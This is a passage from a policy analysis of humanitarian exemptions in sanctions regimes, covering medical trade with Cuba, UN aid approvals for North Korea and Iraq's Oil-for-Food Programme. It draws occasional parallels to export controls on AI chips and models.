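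Cuba would buy more food than medicine under any rules, because it imports 70% to 80% of its food and makes many of its own drugs. In 2017 its state food importer, Alimport, spent about $1.8 billion abroad. Cuba's Foreign Ministry has more recently put the cost of supplying the country's whole list of essential medicines at about $339 million, which suggests that the food market is about five times as large. But American companies supplied roughly 15% of Alimport's purchases by value in 2017, while their medical sales to Cuba that year equalled less than 2% of the estimated cost of medicines. In 2024 the medical share was about 0.1%. The comparison is rough, since the medicines estimate is from a different year and excludes equipment, but market size clearly leaves much of the gap between American food and medical sales unexplained.

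Lack of cash doesn't explain the low medical sales either, unless Cuba puts food far ahead of medicine. Cuban buyers spent $434 million on American food in 2024 and $343,000 on American medical products. But some of the food buyers were private businesses, which don't run hospitals. The credit rules should favour medicine, because the Council says medical sales are exempt from the cash-in-advance requirement. Those rules help explain why American food sales aren't larger, since Vietnamese state companies have given Alimport two years to pay for rice.

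Cuban politics matters more. A 2016 US International Trade Commission report concluded that American restrictions kept suppliers out, but also found large Cuban barriers. National Law Review summarises these as near-total state control of imports and a tendency to make trade decisions for political reasons. The Council gives the example of Alimport, which from 2003 bought less from American companies that it thought were not lobbying hard enough against the embargo. Farmers have more influence in Congress than makers of artificial limbs, so Cuba may have made some of its food purchases to win political support. That would make food sales unusually high, but it does not by itself explain why medical sales were so low.

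Sales during the diplomatic thaw suggest that factors other than the rules also affected trade. The two countries restored relations in 2015, and from then until 2018 medical exports averaged about $5 million a year, ten times their average over the previous 12 years. Food exports fell by more than 40%. The 1992 act still required inspection, so much of the increase in medical exports probably came from warmer relations, though the Council notes that regulators had also let some medical products bypass the act's procedure. Even in the best year, 2022, medical exports were less than 3% of food exports.

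Donations also suggest that a determined sender can cope with the procedure. *Cuba's Acquisition of U.S. Medical Supplies and Food* (dwkcommentaries, 2024) reports $3.6 million of donated American medical products in the first half of 2024, ten times what Cuba bought in the whole year. Donated equipment needs the same licence and monitoring as equipment for sale, but a charity doesn't have to recover its costs from the hospital.

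Cuba Journal's *Cuba's Medical Device Market Potential for U.S. Exporters* attributes low device sales to the difficulty of complying with the 1992 act and to limited opportunities to sell. Today's Medical Developments describes Cuba's device market as the smallest in the Western Hemisphere. The two causes reinforce each other, because a manufacturer has little reason to learn a special licensing procedure for a few small orders. Inspection probably explains a good part of the gap between food and medicine sales, but nobody can say how much, because medicine has never been sold under the food procedure.

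### The embargo and Cuban health

The best-known study of the embargo's effect on health is *Denial of Food and Medicine*, which the American Association for World Health published in March 1997 after a year of research. It concluded that the embargo had seriously harmed Cubans' health and nutrition, and that only heavy government spending on health care had prevented a catastrophe. It blamed the 1992 act in particular. The ban on trade by subsidiaries had cut Cuba off from suppliers in other countries, and American executives said the licensing procedure was arduous enough to discourage medical sales.

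The study covered years in which Cuba had also lost Soviet aid and most of its foreign trade, so it is very hard to say how much illness the embargo caused. The study is better evidence of how companies reacted to the licensing rules, and it describes an embargo that still blocked most food sales. Another 1997 study, by Richard Garfield and Sarah Santana in the *American Journal of Public Health*, found that death rates among women and children had stayed low through the crisis, while adult men and old people had suffered more. Rationing and universal basic health care had protected many people.

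Infant mortality has risen since then. *US Sanctions and the Sharp Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba* (Main, Sammut and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 4.0 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2018 to 9.9 in 2025. If the rate had stayed at its 2018 level, about 1,800 fewer infants would have died. Sanctions may not account for all of these deaths, because Cuba also went through a pandemic and lost many doctors to emigration in those years. The 2025 rate comes from Cuba's health ministry (Rojas, 2026, *Cuba's Leader Says US Embargo Costs Lives*).

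The inspection rule is unlikely to have caused the increase, because it was already in force when Cuba's infant mortality was lower than America's. If sanctions were responsible, they probably did most of their damage by reducing Cuba's income.

### Medicine without electricity

In 2026 Washington kept the exemption for medicine but restricted fuel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* describes severe limits on oil shipments from January and three nationwide blackouts in March, though it also cites years of Cuban underinvestment in energy as a cause. A hospital without reliable power can't keep medicines cold. According to official Cuban figures in Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions endanger patient lives in Cuba* (2026), by August more than 100,000 Cubans were waiting for operations because of shortages and the energy crisis, including over 5,000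 cancer patients. The state biotechnology group, BioCubaFarma, said it could not guarantee supplies of 300 essential medicines because it was struggling to get raw materials. The Cuban government has an interest in blaming Washington, but American reporters have also described the shortages, including in CBS News' *Cuba's doctors confront medicine and supply shortages along with power outages*, a November report from a children's hospital in Havana.

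In March BIS confirmed that exporters could sell fuel to private businesses and individuals in Cuba without a licence. Anyone selling a state hospital diesel for a generator would still need a licence, which BIS considers case by case. Bloomberg's *U.S. Exports to Cuba Jump* (2026) found that American exports of fuel, cars, furniture and appliances had surged by June. But farm exports fell by about a fifth in the first quarter, to $102.8 million, according to CiberCuba's *U.S. agricultural exports to Cuba drop by more than 20% in 2026* (2026).

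A presidential order in May added a second set of sanctions. It lets Washington penalise foreign banks for certain dealings with sanctioned Cubans, so a European bank now has the same kind of reason to refuse payments for medicine for Cuba as for Iran (Morrison Foerster, 2026). OFAC's *FAQ 1253* confirms that transactions already lawful under the older embargo rules remain so. In August, OFAC's *FAQ 1264* (2026) said that Washington did not intend to target foreigners for sending food, medicine or medical devices to Cuba, even if a person sanctioned under the new order was involved. The same applies to spare parts and software updates for those devices. In 2019, by contrast, a foreign seller of medicine risked sanctions if certain Iranian banks were involved.

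But the August assurance is a statement of intent, which OFAC can withdraw. A cautious bank will also notice the campaign's tone. CBS News' *U.S. embargo, sanctions on Cuba impacting power supplies, access to medicine* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in October that the campaign's purpose was to make Cuba's government feel it had no escape valves. In November the Treasury imposed more sanctions, aimed at oil shipping, electronics and technology services, according to Extremera (2026), *OFAC de EE.UU. emite nuevo paquete de sanciones ilegales contra Cuba*, a report for teleSUR, a broadcaster sympathetic to Havana. In August Washington was also preparing to send $100 million of humanitarian aid through independent organisations.

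### When inspection stops the trade

An inspector can check whether a scanner is still in the hospital that bought it and whether ordinary patients are using it. This protects against diversion, such as resale abroad or a move to a military clinic, but not against substitution. So few American medical goods reach Cuba that the record can't show whether inspection deters much diversion.

The cost of inspection depends little on the size of the order. If, for illustration, the licence application and a visit cost a manufacturer $10,000 and it earns 20% on its sales, it has to sell $50,000 of goods to break even. All American companies together exported $52,281 of medical products to Cuba in May 2025. Even a much smaller inspection cost would make it unprofitable to sell a box of surgical gloves.

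Commerce has since created an exception for medical devices that is easier to comply with but does not cover Cuba. Exporters can rely on a signed statement from the recipient or on occasional spot checks by their own staff, an auditor or a charity. BIS officials said they had deliberately included alternatives to on-site inspection, according to JD Supra. A hospital could lie in a signed statement, but the harm would be small if the goods were bandages.

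On-site inspection is easier to justify for AI chips than for medicine. A server with eight advanced chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a $10,000 visit would add only a few per cent to the price. The inspector could count the chips, but finding out what they had been computing would be much harder. If the rule also copied the biotechnology exception, the exemption would cover almost no advanced AI chips, because almost any of them could be used for military work.

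## North Korea: aid approved shipment by shipment

A charity that wants to send a medical scanner to North Korea needs the agreement of all 15 members of the UN Security Council, and often national permits as well, whereas a company selling one to a Cuban hospital needs permission from the US government. The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, through Resolution 1718, after the country's first nuclear test. The 1718 Committee, made up of the Council's members, oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus.

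For ten years the sanctions mainly covered weapons, luxury goods and the assets of named people and companies. In 2016 and 2017 the Council extended them to most of the economy, and ordinary medical aid began to need the committee's approval.

### A ban written in customs codes

The broadest ban came in December 2017, after a missile test. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* forbids every country to supply North Korea with industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel or other metals. It defines these goods by chapters 72 to 89 of the Harmonized System, the international customs classification. Customs officers can therefore enforce the ban without knowing anything about missiles. But the chapters sort goods by material and function, not danger, so the ban covers wheelchairs as vehicles and hospital sterilisers as machinery. It has an exception for spare parts for listed models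 of North Korean civilian airliners, but none for medical equipment.

Officials also seem to have applied the ban more broadly than it was written. Syringes, ultrasound scanners and X-ray machines belong to chapter 90, which the ban does not mention, but all three were on a list of prohibited humanitarian goods compiled by the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions. *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (Féron, Fortier and colleagues, 2019) concludes from the list that officials were treating anything with a metal part as banned. The report was commissioned by Korea Peace Now, a women's campaign to end the Korean War.

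The metal ban delayed the opening of a children's rehabilitation centre in Pyongyang. Ignis Community, an American charity, built it to treat children with cerebral palsy and autism, with room for 450 outpatients a day. The building was complete by 2019, but the equipment contained metal and needed an exemption. Féron and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the charity, say the opening had been delayed since 2016. The metal ban began in December 2017, so it can explain only the later part of that delay.

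Sometimes the vehicles carrying the aid caused the problem. In late 2018 South Korea planned to send North Korea 200,000 doses of the flu drug Tamiflu. According to Oh, in *UNSC grants sanctions waivers to 10 organizations this year for humanitarian aid*, the United States reportedly objected that the trucks taking the drug over the border might breach the sanctions. The governments settled the matter early the next year, when Seoul already risked missing the best time to deliver a flu drug.

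### What an application contains

Resolution 2397 lets the committee exempt any activity, whatever the product, case by case, if the exemption is necessary for the work of aid organisations or serves another purpose consistent with the sanctions. But the procedure is for international and non-governmental organisations, so it covers aid much better than trade. A North Korean hospital that wants to buy a Chinese water pump, for example, has no evident way to apply.

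Under the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018), applicants should describe each item, if possible by make and model, and give its quantity, value, shipping date and route. They should also name everyone involved, describe the payments, and explain how they will prevent diversion. Most charities apply through their own government. UN agencies, the Red Cross and groups with two approvals in the past 18 months can apply to the committee directly.

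The UN 1718 Sanctions Committee (2021) allowed UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to send North Korea goods that included 8,170 plastic face shields worth $9,150.40. The approval gives the thickness of the plastic (0.3 mm), the width of the headband and the length of its foam padding. Open Nuclear Network's *The impact of sanctions on humanitarian assistance to the DPRK* estimates that a single project can require several thousand pieces of information like these. UNICEF also promised that its international staff would check how health workers used the shields, although the last of the UN's foreign staff had left North Korea in March 2021.

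If the specifications, quantities or delivery plan change, the applicant has to write to the committee again. That would be tolerable for a server full of AI chips, which stays the same for years, but very awkward for a hosted model that its developer updates every few weeks.

The committee publishes its approval letters so that banks, suppliers and customs officers can verify them. The letters are more useful to a cautious bank than general guidance, but they don't offer the protection of the Swiss channel for Iran, because the committee cannot waive American or other national rules.

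### From 99 days to 15, and back to months

In 2018 the committee took an average of 99 days to approve a request, according to 38 North's *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019). In the first part of 2019 it took 15 days. These averages leave out requests that the committee refused or had not yet decided, so they understate how long applicants waited. NK News reports that approvals rose from 15 in 2018 to 38 in 2019. There is no published count of refusals, so the refusal rate can't be calculated.

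The guidance notice of August 2018 probably helped, but the ban itself had not changed. Oh attributes the faster approvals mainly to a change in the American position. Aid groups had complained of American obstruction in 2018, and because approval requires consensus, one unwilling member can delay items such as wheelchairs.

Later reforms dealt with what happened after approval. Exemptions originally lasted six months, but Féron and colleagues estimate that buying, making, testing and delivering aid took at least nine to twelve. In November 2020 the committee extended the standard period to nine months, relaxed its limits on separate shipments and promised faster decisions on extensions and emergencies (United Nations, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Notice on Exemption Procedure*, 2020). It did not adopt the Panel of Experts' more useful proposal, a "white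 list" of low-risk goods that would need no application.

The need for consensus caused long delays again in 2025. Seventeen projects that UNICEF and various charities submitted in the first half of that year waited until early 2026 for approval, according to an unnamed source in To Vima's *UN Panel Approves Sanctions Exemptions for North Korea Aid*. The Sun Malaysia cites a South Korean newspaper report that President Trump personally agreed to let them through. If a group of allies ran a joint AI restriction by consensus, any one of them could block a hospital's request for reasons unrelated to the hospital.

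### Approved aid that nobody would pay for or carry

The UN agencies' banking channel into North Korea collapsed in September 2017, three months before Resolution 2397. Open Nuclear Network mainly blames American secondary sanctions. Aid officials resorted to carrying thousands of euros in cash across the border to pay their running costs. Ignis's bank had asked it to close its accounts in February 2017. The Finnish charity Fida ended its North Korean programme in 2019, saying that financial sanctions had made the work impossible.

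Shipping firms also took a long time to load an approved cargo of medicines because they feared American penalties, according to KIHASA, a South Korean research institute. The 1718 Committee said in its 2020 notice that it was working to create a "stable and risk-free banking channel", and the same sentence appears in the 2023 version.

### The estimate of 3,968 deaths

Féron and colleagues estimate that delays and funding gaps in UN programmes may have caused more than 3,968 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children. According to the 38 North essay, which shares an author with their report, the researchers compared the number of people each programme had planned to reach with the number it did reach. They then used published studies to estimate how many of the people missed would have survived with help.

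| Programme | People missed | Estimated deaths | Deaths attributed to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of severe acute malnutrition | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
| Vitamin A | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water and sanitation | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency kits for childbirth | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
| Total | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

The last column matters most for judging the exemption, but it has the weakest basis. The researchers had no measure of how much each programme lost by waiting, so they assumed that every programme ran at half capacity for 99 days, a loss of 13.6% of a year, and attributed about that share of each programme's deaths to delay. Assuming a complete stop over the same period would have given about 1,080 deaths, and assuming a loss of only a tenth of capacity would have given about 110.

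The assumption also fits poorly with the malnutrition programme's results. Running at half capacity for 99 days would have left about 8,100 of its 60,000 children untreated, unless the programme caught up later, but it missed 5,000 for all reasons combined. Estimates of deaths can also vary considerably. An earlier calculation, in Global Health NOW's *How Sanctions Hurt North Korea's Children* (2019), put deaths from untreated malnutrition and lack of vitamin A at up to 2,772, compared with 1,993 in the table.

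The 38 North essay presents its total as a way to "reframe the thinking about sanctions", not as an accurate count. It also argues that the true number is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out charities' programmes and problems with banks and carriers. Both points are reasonable. The estimate makes it plausible that the exemption procedure caused hundreds of deaths in 2018, but it cannot establish the number.

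It better supports a different conclusion, that lack of money did more damage than paperwork. The researchers attributed 87% of the deaths to funding gaps. Donors gave $27.2 million of the $111 million the UN requested for 2018. Sanctions may have discouraged some donors, but aid to North Korea had fallen below $40 million a year after 2014, before the broad trade bans. Open Nuclear Network attributes that fall mainly to aid agencies' view that other countries' emergencies were more urgent.

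### The border closure

In January 2020 North Korea closed its border to keep out COVID-19 and stopped admitting foreigners. After that, most aid would have been stuck even if the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee had approved every request the day it arrived. Christian Friends of Korea, an American charity, received an exemption in December 2019 for goods to treat children and patients with tuberculosis or hepatitis. Four years later it was still asking for more time to buy and ship them, though the committee answered its latest request within a week (UN 1718 Sanctions Committee, 2023).

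The effects of the sanctions are therefore clearest in 2018 and 2019. Ryder, Ham and Park, in *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*, report that North Korea's foreign trade fell by 48.8% in 2018 and its economy shrank by 4.1%. The grain harvest fell by 9%, and the likely causes included drought and limits on fuel, machinery and spare parts. Trade with China fell much further, from $6 billion in 2016 to $320 million in 2021, but by then the closed border was causing much of the decline.

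Government figures from before the closure show that the share of children with stunted growth fell from 19% in 2017 to 17% in 2020, but that maternal mortality rose between 2014 and 2019. Neither trend isolates the effect of sanctions.

### Does aid free money for weapons?

Resolution 2397 accuses North Korea of a "massive diversion of its scarce resources" to nuclear weapons and missiles. Critics of aid conclude that aid such as syringes lets the government spend more on missiles. The committee's application form covers the diversion of aid itself, but not the substitution of aid for government spending.

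There is some reason for concern that aid may have replaced government spending. Ryder and colleagues cite a World Health Organization report that North Korea spent about 6.1% of its national income on health, excluding foreign aid, compared with an average of 5.4% in lower- and middle-income countries. The government has also shared the cost of vaccines with Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and might have paid for more of them if donors had not.

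Aid of $40 million a year is worth only about 0.26% of North Korea's economy, given a population of 25 million and a national income of roughly $618 per person. Even if every donated dollar replaced a dollar of state spending, the government would gain little, though savings in foreign currency, which it badly lacks, would matter more. The Council also accuses the government of neglecting its people to pay for missiles. If that is true, the government probably would not have bought many of the donated goods itself, so the aid would replace less state spending.

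How much state spending aid replaces therefore depends on the type of aid. Before Ignis began its work, North Korea had no official medical specialty for cerebral palsy or autism, so equipment for children with these conditions replaces almost no state spending. Aid may replace more spending on vaccines that the government already helps to buy. The weapons programme has continued to grow while aid has fallen, which suggests that aid was never essential to it, but nobody seems to have measured how much money aid frees.

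### What Resolution 2664 changed

In December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which created a standing humanitarian exception to asset freezes in UN sanctions. An asset freeze normally forbids anyone to give money, goods or services to a listed person or company. UN agencies and certain other aid groups may now do so when necessary to deliver aid or support basic human needs. If a listed North Korean company runs a port, for example, UNICEF can pay the company's unloading fee without asking the 1718 Committee.

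UNICEF still has to ask permission to bring in the metal-framed hospital beds on the ship, because Resolution 2664 does not change the bans on goods. The committee confirmed this in a notice in June 2023. The resolution also does not oblige a bank to make the payment, nor does it protect the bank from American sanctions.

The exception may also exclude some charities that need it. It covers non-governmental groups that take part in UN appeals, response plans or coordination groups, but the UN stopped including North Korea in its annual appeals in 2021. A small charity there may have to qualify as a UN agency's partner, or ask the committee to add it.

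In February 2023, the European Union wrote the exception into the laws it uses to carry out UN asset freezes. It later did the same for some asset freezes it had imposed itself. These changes, too, concern frozen assets and leave separate bans on goods in place.

### Approvals in 2026

By June 2026 the United States had stopped blocking the review of aid projects, which Russia welcomed, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026). But that month OFAC published a list of medical devices that its general licence for North Korea no longer covers, so exporters now need a specific licence for them. The list includes oxygen generators, some diagnostic imaging equipment, carbon dioxide incubators and pumps that move more than a litre a minute (IANS's *US tightens licensing requirements for certain medical device exports to N. Korea*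 (2026)).

OFAC's list is still much less burdensome than the UN ban. It covers the devices that worry American officials and leaves the rest under a standing permission, while the UN procedure requires an application even for a wheelchair.

On 18 September Ignis received a UN exemption to send medical equipment for children with developmental disabilities. *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026) reports that this was the first humanitarian exemption the committee had confirmed in four months. Because Ignis is American, it will also need a specific licence from OFAC for any items in the shipment that are on the June list.

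## Iraq: medical goods with military uses

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 661, which banned most trade with Iraq. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year, but the Council refused to lift the embargo until Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. The 661 Committee, which included all 15 Council members, made decisions by consensus. Its members had good reason to be suspicious of Iraq, because Saddam Hussein's government had attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with poison gas in 1988.

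Hospitals and waterworks needed many goods that a weapons programme could also use. Chlorine purifies drinking water but is also a poison gas. Some antibiotics treat common infections as well as anthrax, and medical laboratories use sterilisers and centrifuges that could also serve a biological weapons programme. Banning all these goods would have made people ill. Gordon's *Cool War* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency warned in January 1991 that without chlorine Iraq could suffer epidemics of cholera, hepatitis and typhoid.

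The embargo exempted medicine, but Iraq could not sell the oil that would have paid for it. The Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in December 1996, was meant to solve this by letting Iraq sell oil if the buyers paid into an escrow account. The UN controlled the account and used it to pay for approved goods. GAO's *United Nations* (2006), a review by the US Congress's auditors, gives the initial limit on sales as $1 billion of oil every 90 days. The Security Council removed the limit in 1999. Iraq chose the suppliers and negotiated the contracts, and the UN decided which contracts to approve.

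### One objection was enough

At first most contracts went to the 661 Committee one by one, and any member could put a contract on hold by objecting to it or asking for more information. By March 2001 the United States had holds on more than 1,600 contracts worth $3.3 billion, according to Reuters' *UN Wants Civilian Imports to Iraq* (2001). Britain had joined the holds on about $400 million of these contracts, and few other countries examined the contracts. UN staff could already approve food contracts without asking the committee. Many holds were on equipment for telecommunications and for power grids, which hospitals and water pumps also depend on.

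Gordon, who studies the ethics of international relations, obtained confidential UN documents about the holds. One French contract for intensive-care ventilators had been on hold for more than five months, although France had promptly supplied the technical details the committee wanted. In March 2002 the United States was still blocking $25 million of hospital essentials, such as sterilisers and oxygen plants, that UN weapons inspectors had cleared. Some delays were due to a shortage of staff, not security concerns. In April 2000 the United States released $275 million of contracts after assigning more staff to read them.

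A hold on one part could also make the rest of a project useless. Iraq got permission to buy a sewage-treatment plant but not the generator to run it.

American and British delegates replied that these were dual-use goods, which they could not release without detailed information and monitoring. GAO later gave their caution some support, concluding that the two countries' reviews had limited Iraq's efforts to obtain military equipment by keeping out dual-use items. That is a good reason to review the contracts, but it does not explain why a ventilator should take five months.

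Chlorine was monitored instead of blocked. UN staff tracked every canister from the contract to the disposal of the empty container, and deliveries were regular. Yet in 2001 the United States blocked water tankers because they might carry chemical weapons, though UN inspectors had no objection. A tanker is harder to monitor than a canister at a waterworks because it moves around and lasts for years. But Iraq was in a drought, and the committee could have approved the tankers on condition that UN staff spot-checked them.

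### The vaccine dispute

Critics were angriest about vaccines. In early 2001 the United States had holds on $280 million of medical supplies, including vaccines against hepatitis, tetanus and diphtheria. American officials argued that Iraq might use the vaccines to make biological weapons. According to Gordon, European weapons experts said this was impossible, and UN health agencies objected strongly.

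The French envoy, Yves Doutriaux, told the Security Council that the holds were incomprehensible and imposed without regard for the health of 4.7 million Iraqi children. His American counterpart, James Cunningham, replied that Washington was blocking only two vaccine contracts. He said some vaccines could be used in connection with biological weapons, but gave no details. He said the real problem was that Iraq had cut its oil exports, leaving the programme short of money. Both sides could cite a report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, which attributed the vaccine shortages to late orders and irregular deliveries as well as to holds.

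According to Gordon, Washington announced in March that it was lifting the holds, after journalists had written about them. UN News' *Iraq* reports that in June the committee approved four vaccine contracts worth $10.48 million, on condition that UN observers closely monitored the vaccines' use. The UN expected these vaccines to meet Iraq's reported shortages. The escrow account then had about $2.2 billion and €1.85 billion available for new orders, so a lack of money was not delaying the vaccines.

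The original hold is hard to defend because, if monitoring made the vaccines safe enough to send in June, the committee could have required it in January. But Iraq's complaints were not always true. In March 2002 its state news agency accused Washington and London of blocking measles vaccine. A State Department official replied that there were no holds on the vaccine and that the committee had approved four million doses the previous June (Domowitz, 2002, *State Department Says Iraq Obstructs UN Oil-for-Food Program*).

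### The Goods Review List

In May 2002, Security Council Resolution 1409 reversed the default by letting Iraq buy any civilian product unless it appeared on a Goods Review List of dual-use items. Military goods remained banned. In *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime*, Wagner (2002) described the change as effectively lifting the embargo on civilian trade.

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq, Extends 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002) sets out the procedure. A supplier's government sent the contract to the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme, which had ten working days to register it. Experts from UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had ten working days to compare it with the list, and the contract was approved if they did nothing.

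If they found a listed item, they had to explain their finding in writing. The supplier's government then had ten working days to contest it before the item went to the 661 Committee, which had ten more to decide. As before, the item was approved if the committee did not respond in time. The unlisted goods in the same contract could go ahead in the meantime. Under these rules, an unlisted item should have taken at most four weeks and a listed one about eight.

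In practice a review could take much longer, because a request for information paused the deadline and the supplier had 90 days to answer. The committee still decided on listed items under its old procedures, which let a single member refuse them. Gordon reports that critics objected that the reform would change little, since reviewers routinely classed power and water equipment as dual-use.

When UN staff began applying the new procedure in mid-July 2002, 2,200 contracts worth almost $5.5 billion were on hold, according to the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002). About $4.7 billion of this was for humanitarian supplies and the rest was for the oil industry. A month later the total had fallen to $5.08 billion, but new reviews had freed only about $40 million of goods. One likely cause of the rest of the fall is that UN staff returned old contracts with dual-use items to the suppliers,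 who could apply again. Returned contracts no longer counted as on hold, even though the hospitals and waterworks had not received the equipment.

Approvals later increased. According to United Nations figures, by January 2003 UN staff had approved 999 formerly held contracts, worth more than $1.7 billion, after the inspectors found no listed items in them. That was equivalent to about two-thirds of the number of humanitarian contracts on hold in July, but only a little over a third of their value. One contract, for $80 million of power-station turbines, had been on hold since December 2000. UN staff approved it in October 2002, after the supplier provided more information and the inspectors found no listed items.

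Many contracts held under the old system contained nothing on the new list. Since the United States had co-sponsored the resolution that adopted the list, this suggests that the old system held more goods than even the United States thought necessary. Some of the goods still did not arrive, because Iraq's oil income was too low to pay for them. In July 2002, 1,001 approved contracts worth about $2 billion had no funding, including $166 million for health.

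### A million doses of atropine

Hospitals use atropine to resuscitate patients after heart attacks. Armies also issue it to soldiers as an antidote to nerve gas. In November 2002, American officials said Iraq was trying to buy 1.25 million doses in the self-injection kits that soldiers carry, according to VOA's *US Concerned Over Iraqi Effort to Buy Nerve Gas Antidote* (2002). The officials feared that Iraq wanted to protect its own troops while using nerve gas against an invading army.

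The quantity and packaging made this a reasonable concern. The Irish Times' *Drug to counter effects of nerve gas bought* reported that the orders far exceeded normal hospital needs. But Iraq had submitted an order to the UN, which would be unusual if it were trying to hide preparations for an attack. Secretary of State Colin Powell said he did not know whether it was legitimate, a threat or disinformation. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical weapons.

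Before May 2002 the United States could block sales of atropine to Iraq but rarely did so, according to The Washington Post (2009). Under the new procedure it could no longer stop a suspicious order, because atropine was not on the Goods Review List.

The UN Security Council closed the gap with *Resolution 1454 (2002)*, passed on 30 December. The committee now had to review orders for stronger atropine solutions, auto-injectors and four antibiotics, but only for quantities above a set rate of consumption. UN staff were to base the rates on typical civilian use at different times of year, and to approve anything below them. A hospital could keep buying atropine for its patients, but an order for a million injectors would go to the committee.

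Russia and Syria abstained. According to Kerr's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*, Russia objected mainly to new limits on heavy trucks, which it sold to Iraq, and Syria thought the resolution too strict while Iraq was cooperating with inspectors. An Iraqi state newspaper called the resolution deliberate harm. The rates were barely tested, because the UN had until the end of February 2003 to set them and the invasion began in March.

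### Which default to choose

When a list permits sales by default, a government that wants to stop one has to write down its concerns in advance and have somebody read the contract before the deadline, whereas if everything needs approval, it can stop a sale by doing nothing. Permitting by default is a large advantage for patients, and Iraq's experience suggests that it matters even when the officials are the same and equally suspicious.

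The drawback is that dangerous goods pass until somebody thinks of listing them. Closing the atropine gap took seven weeks after the order became public, even with the world's most powerful government pushing for it. Injectors delivered in that time would have been very hard to recover, as a shipment of AI chips would be.

Permitting by default also works best when an inspector can recognise a risky item from its description. Chips suit this approach because their performance can be measured. Quantity limits could help too, since a hospital needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, although many small buyers could pool theirs. A general AI model fits a list of risky items less well, because the biology knowledge that makes it useful to a doctor may also worry a weapons inspector, and there is no quantity to count.

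### How many children died?

Gordon wrote that sanctions had killed an estimated 500,000 Iraqi children under five. The number goes back to a 1999 UNICEF survey. UNICEF supervised the interviews in the Kurdish north, which Baghdad did not control. In the centre and south it worked with Saddam Hussein's government, which provided the interviewers. There, the survey found that deaths before the age of five rose from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. UNICEF's director said that half a million fewer children under five would have died in 1991–98 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

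Later surveys found no such rise. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares the 1999 results with surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, which together covered about 75,000 households. All three later surveys put the death rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted.

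They could not establish whether officials had interfered with the interviews or altered the data afterwards. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because older women tend to under-report children who died long ago. But women would have had to forget about 70% of the deaths in three separate surveys. The organisers of the 2004 survey were so surprised by the low numbers that they sent interviewers back to every household, and the numbers stayed low. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the advocacy group GICJ, rejects the finding. The UN, however, accepted the lower death rates and raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

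Opponents of sanctions used the false numbers to argue for ending the embargo, and in 2010 Tony Blair used them to claim that the invasion had saved children's lives.

The evidence does not show that the sanctions were harmless. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that they greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, and the later surveys suggest a slight rise in child deaths in 1991, when there was also a war. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a 2003 analysis by Iraq's health ministry suggesting that health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. Malnutrition and dirty water were serious problems. The sanctions could also have done harm even if the death rate stayed level, because it might otherwise have fallen, as it did in neighbouring countries. But Iraq's progress had slowed in the early 1980s, before the sanctions, and Dyson and Cetorelli consider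 sanctions a very small part of the damage done under Saddam Hussein.

Estimates of the extra child deaths still differ widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98 and another of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96. The higher estimate depends on the discredited survey. No estimate separates deaths caused by contract holds from those caused by bombed power stations, lost oil income or the government's own choices. The holds kept medical equipment from hospitals, but nobody knows how many patients died as a result.

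### Kickbacks on medicine and food

While the committee was studying pumps and vaccines, Iraq was taking money from the programme by inflating contract prices. The escrow account was supposed to ensure that oil money bought only approved goods, but Iraq negotiated the contracts and could ask suppliers to overcharge and return the difference. For example, a company selling $1 million of medicine might bill the UN for $1.1 million and pay $100,000 to Baghdad as a fee for "after-sales service". The medicine would arrive and pass every inspection, and the government would have $100,000 to spend as it liked.

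The UN appointed Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to investigate. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) put Iraq's illicit income from the programme at $1.8 billion. After-sales fees brought in $1.02 billion, charges for transport inside Iraq $530 million, and surcharges on oil $229 million. The after-sales fees and transport charges were kickbacks on goods. Together they equalled about 4.5% of the $34.5 billion of goods sold, and they involved the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers. Some of those suppliers may not have known about the kickbacks, because an agent could have made the payment.

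Iraq earned much more by smuggling oil, about $10.9 billion according to a CIA investigation that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. But that trade evaded the embargo altogether, so the money did not come through the humanitarian exemption.

The kickbacks lasted because contract checks, as GAO found, concentrated on dual-use items. GAO also found that the programme had left out an earlier proposal to review prices and quality. Suppliers complained that Iraq was demanding kickbacks, but the Office of the Iraq Programme did not pass the complaints on to the 661 Committee.

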